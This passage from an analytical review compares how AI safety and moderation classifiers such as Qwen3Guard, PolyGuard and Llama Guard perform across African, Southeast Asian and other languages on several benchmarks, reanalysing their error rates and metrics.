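| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Mean of all 15† | 83.5 | 66.7 | 61.7 |

The English column is an imperfect baseline. It covers 2,449 items, while the African test sets have 2,307 in total, because the quality filter removed a different share in each language. The English conversations are also unusually easy for strong models, perhaps because similar models wrote them to either follow the policy or break it. Even so, a modest change in the mix of items can't explain a mean drop of 17 points, but translation errors that the filter missed could account for some of it.

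The other two columns appear to use the same conversations, so comparing them isolates the effect of translating the policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard loses another 30 points, while Qwen3Guard gains 12. Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and NeMoGuard judge by fixed harm categories and weren't built to apply a policy supplied with the conversation. Many of the policies fall outside those categories, such as one on whether a chatbot presents becoming a pastor as a way to get rich. Their low English scores therefore reflect this mismatch with the task more than their ability to handle English.

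PolyGuard scores slightly higher outside English, which Abdullahi and colleagues describe as comparative robustness, but its F1 is below 66.7 in every setting. A program that flagged every conversation would score 66.7 if half the conversations break the policy, as the design implies.

CultureGuard, a multilingual classifier, shows that F1 and miss rate can lead to opposite conclusions. Abdullahi and colleagues report that it misses the largest share of violations in English, and suggest that multilingual training may have weakened its English protection. Yet its F1 is 20 points higher in English. Since misses and F1 are both lower outside English, false alarms must be higher there. Assuming again that half the conversations break the policy, CultureGuard wrongly flags at least 52% of the compliant ones when everything is in an African language (author's arithmetic). Its lower miss rate outside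 English therefore probably comes from flagging far more conversations, whether or not they break the policy.

The figures for single languages are less certain. When both texts are in the African language, the average error rate across models is 44% in Nyanja, 42% in Luganda, 32% in Zulu and 24% in Swahili. But Nyanja has only 39 test items, which gives an interval of about 30 to 59% (author's arithmetic). Nyanja is very likely harder for the models than Swahili, which has 435 items, but it may be no harder than Zulu.

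### Language against culture in Southeast Asia

SEA-SafeguardBench has the best-controlled comparison of languages among these benchmarks, because every item has an English version. Tasawong and colleagues score it with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve across all thresholds. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the share of harmful items, so AUPRC, unlike AUC, depends on that share.

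All 24 systems in the main results score lower in the seven Southeast Asian languages than in English, both on the general prompts and on the "in-the-wild" prompts about local topics. The mean drop is 5.7 points on the general prompts and 6.1 on the local ones. Tamil and Burmese have the lowest scores. The drop varies widely between systems. On the general prompts, it is 15.5 points for the smallest PolyGuard model and 0.8 for GPT-OSS 20B.

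The prompts asking for culturally harmful articles or instructions seem to show a much larger effect. Scores on them are about 36 points lower than on the general prompts, both in English and in the other languages. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this drop to poor knowledge of local norms and taboos, but some of it must come from the smaller share of harmful prompts, which is 22% in this set and 58% in the general one. That difference alone would lower a random ranking's score by 36 points, though it would lower a good classifier's score by less.

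The responses are a fairer test because the harmful share is similar in both parts. It is 42% in the general part and about 39% in the cultural one (author's arithmetic), with "sensitive" responses counted as harmful, as the researchers do. Scores still fall by 21 points, so there is a large cultural effect even when the class mix is similar. Some of that drop may come from the sensitive responses, since even the annotators disagreed about them.

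Llama Guard 3's F1 is 16.9 on cultural prompts about Myanmar, compared with over 40 for every other country. The prompts behind this score are in English, so the low score can't be a failure to read Burmese. It may not be a cultural failure either, because only eight of the 215 English prompts about Myanmar are harmful, compared with 76 of the 215 about Thailand. A classifier that caught half the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of the others in both sets would have an F1 of 17 for Myanmar and 55 for Thailand (author's arithmetic).

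The Thai in-the-wild prompts provide much better evidence of a content gap. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 48.7 on their English versions and over 70 on the English versions of the other countries' prompts. Half of each country's prompts are harmful, so the class mix can't explain the difference. Either Llama Guard 3 has less knowledge of Thai topics or the Thai annotators wrote subtler prompts.

### Implicit hate, with native speakers as the reference

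The October 2026 study *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* covers implicit hate (hate without slurs or profanity) in 11 languages, with test cases that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmless cases resemble hate speech on the surface. Some, for example, are replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The researchers tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. This table gives the error rates, in percent, for the two largest models in seven of the languages. "Wrongly flagged" refers to the harmless cases.

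| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: wrongly flagged | Missed | AUC | PolyGuard: wrongly flagged | Missed | AUC | Native annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.84 | 60.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 25.1 | 10.0 | 0.84 | 58.9 | 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 30.3 | 12.1 | 0.80 | 63.0 | 5.0 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 0.78 | 65.4 | 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Mandarin | 23.0 | 24.3 | 0.80 | 61.2 | 5.7 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
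| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 0.59 | 69.0 | 15.9 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9 | 77.1 | 0.54 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The last column shows the balanced accuracy of individual native annotators on the same cases. Comparing it with the systems' AUC slightly favours the systems, because a badly placed threshold does not lower AUC. Even so, the system scores reliably below the annotators in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs.

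This standard is better than a fixed pass mark because it accounts for how hard the cases are in each language, but it is stricter in some languages than in others. The English cases include only those where most annotators had already agreed with the official label, which raises the annotators' score to 0.99. Without English, 46 of the remaining 50 pairs fall below the standard. Three of the four exceptions are in French, where the systems meet the standard mainly because it is low. The annotators labelled 55% of the harmless French cases hateful.

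False-alarm rates and miss rates are misleading on their own. Qwen3Guard flags only 19.9% of harmless Hindi cases, its lowest rate for any language tested, but it also misses 77.1% of the hate aimed at people in Hindi. In Arabic, PolyGuard misses 15.9% of cases and Qwen3Guard misses 63.4%, yet their AUC is the same. PolyGuard misses fewer because it flags more Arabic text, including 69% of the harmless cases, and not because it is better at recognising implicit hate.

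The toxicity classifier's scores aren't comparable across languages, and they separate hateful from harmless text poorly. Its typical score for a harmless case is 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold lets through more hate in French and blocks more harmless text in Portuguese. Its AUC is between 0.52 and 0.64, so setting a separate threshold for each language would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

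Some of the gap between the best and worst languages could be due to chance. In the researchers' simulations, ten languages with the same true error rate of 10% typically showed a gap of 9.2 points between best and worst with 100 cases per language, and 4.6 points with 400. The researchers recommend shuffling the results across languages to see how large a gap chance produces, because an ordinary bootstrap interval for the gap is unreliable. PolyGuard's miss rate ranges from 0.7% to 40% across languages, with about 140 cases in each, and chance can't plausibly explain so wide a range.

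Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard normally classify requests to a chatbot, but the researchers gave them hateful statements presented as requests, so the results don't show how the classifiers perform in normal use. The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as a pass. Counting it as a flag would have flagged at least 78% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages. Two of the three authors work at Tuteliq, which builds its own moderation systems.

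### Possible explanations

Training languages seem to explain only some of the differences between languages. WildGuard was trained in English, and its performance drops sharply in Tamil. IndicGuard does worse in the six languages missing from its training data. But Nemotron gained as much in Vietnamese and Russian, which were not in its safety training data, as in its training languages. PolyGuard is close to chance on implicit hate in Arabic and Hindi, although its training data includes both. For Hindi, the script may be the reason, because the test uses Latin letters instead of the usual Devanagari, but that doesn't explain the Arabic result.

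The text used to train the underlying model before its safety training may matter more, though the evidence is mixed. Tasawong and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B with SEA-LION, a Gemma model with extensive extra training on Southeast Asian text. With ordinary instructions, the two scored almost the same on cultural prompts in the local languages. Adding an instruction to consider the norms of the country concerned raised SEA-LION's score by 7.3 points, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5 and Llama 3.3's by 2.7. Regional training seems to supply knowledge that the classifier uses only when instructed to.

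Larger models usually have smaller gaps between languages. SEA-SafeguardBench includes five model families in two sizes, and in all five the larger model has the smaller gap between English and the other languages on general prompts. In the Llama Guard 3 family, for example, the gap is 8.5 points at 1 billion parameters and 3.5 at 8 billion (author's arithmetic). On implicit hate, however, the larger Qwen3Guard has a wider spread between languages than the smaller one. Its average AUC over nine languages is 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the smaller model, but AUC rises only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stays at 0.54 in Hindi.

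Translated items might also overstate or understate language gaps. SEA-SafeguardBench offers a way to check, because annotators edited machine translations for the general prompts but wrote the in-the-wild prompts themselves in both languages. The language gap is nearly the same in the two parts, 5.7 and 6.1 points, so careful translation doesn't seem to distort it much. This is weaker evidence about benchmarks that use unedited machine translation.

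### Is English always best served?

Classifiers usually do best in English when the test items match across languages, but there are exceptions. On PolyGuardPrompts, Gemma classifies responses better in eight of the 11 other languages than in English. The toxicity classifier in the implicit-hate study has its lowest AUC in English. HaloGuard's smaller model appears to do better in ten European languages than in English. In the item-response study of chat models, English was the least safe language for 22 of 61 configurations.

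The answer can also change from test to test for the same classifier. Here are Qwen3Guard's results on five tests. The tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinguaSafe | F1 | 75.9 | 73.2 to 77.9 |
| RabakBench | F1 | 79.0 (Singlish) | 82.5 to 84.3 |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, general prompts | AUPRC | 94.1 | 90.6 on average |
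| UbuntuGuard, both texts translated | F1 | 63.7 | 41.8 overall |
| Implicit hate | AUC | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 |

RabakBench is the only one of the five benchmarks on which scores are higher in every other language than in the English variety, Singlish. This is weak evidence of an exception, because Singlish is harder for many classifiers than standard English and the large share of harmful items raises the scores of classifiers that flag more. Llama Guard 4's high Tamil score on RabakBench is weak evidence for the same two reasons. SEA-SafeguardBench uses standard English for its general prompts and a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. On those prompts, Llama Guard 4 scores 92.6 in English and averages 84.6 across seven Southeast Asian languages, including Tamil.
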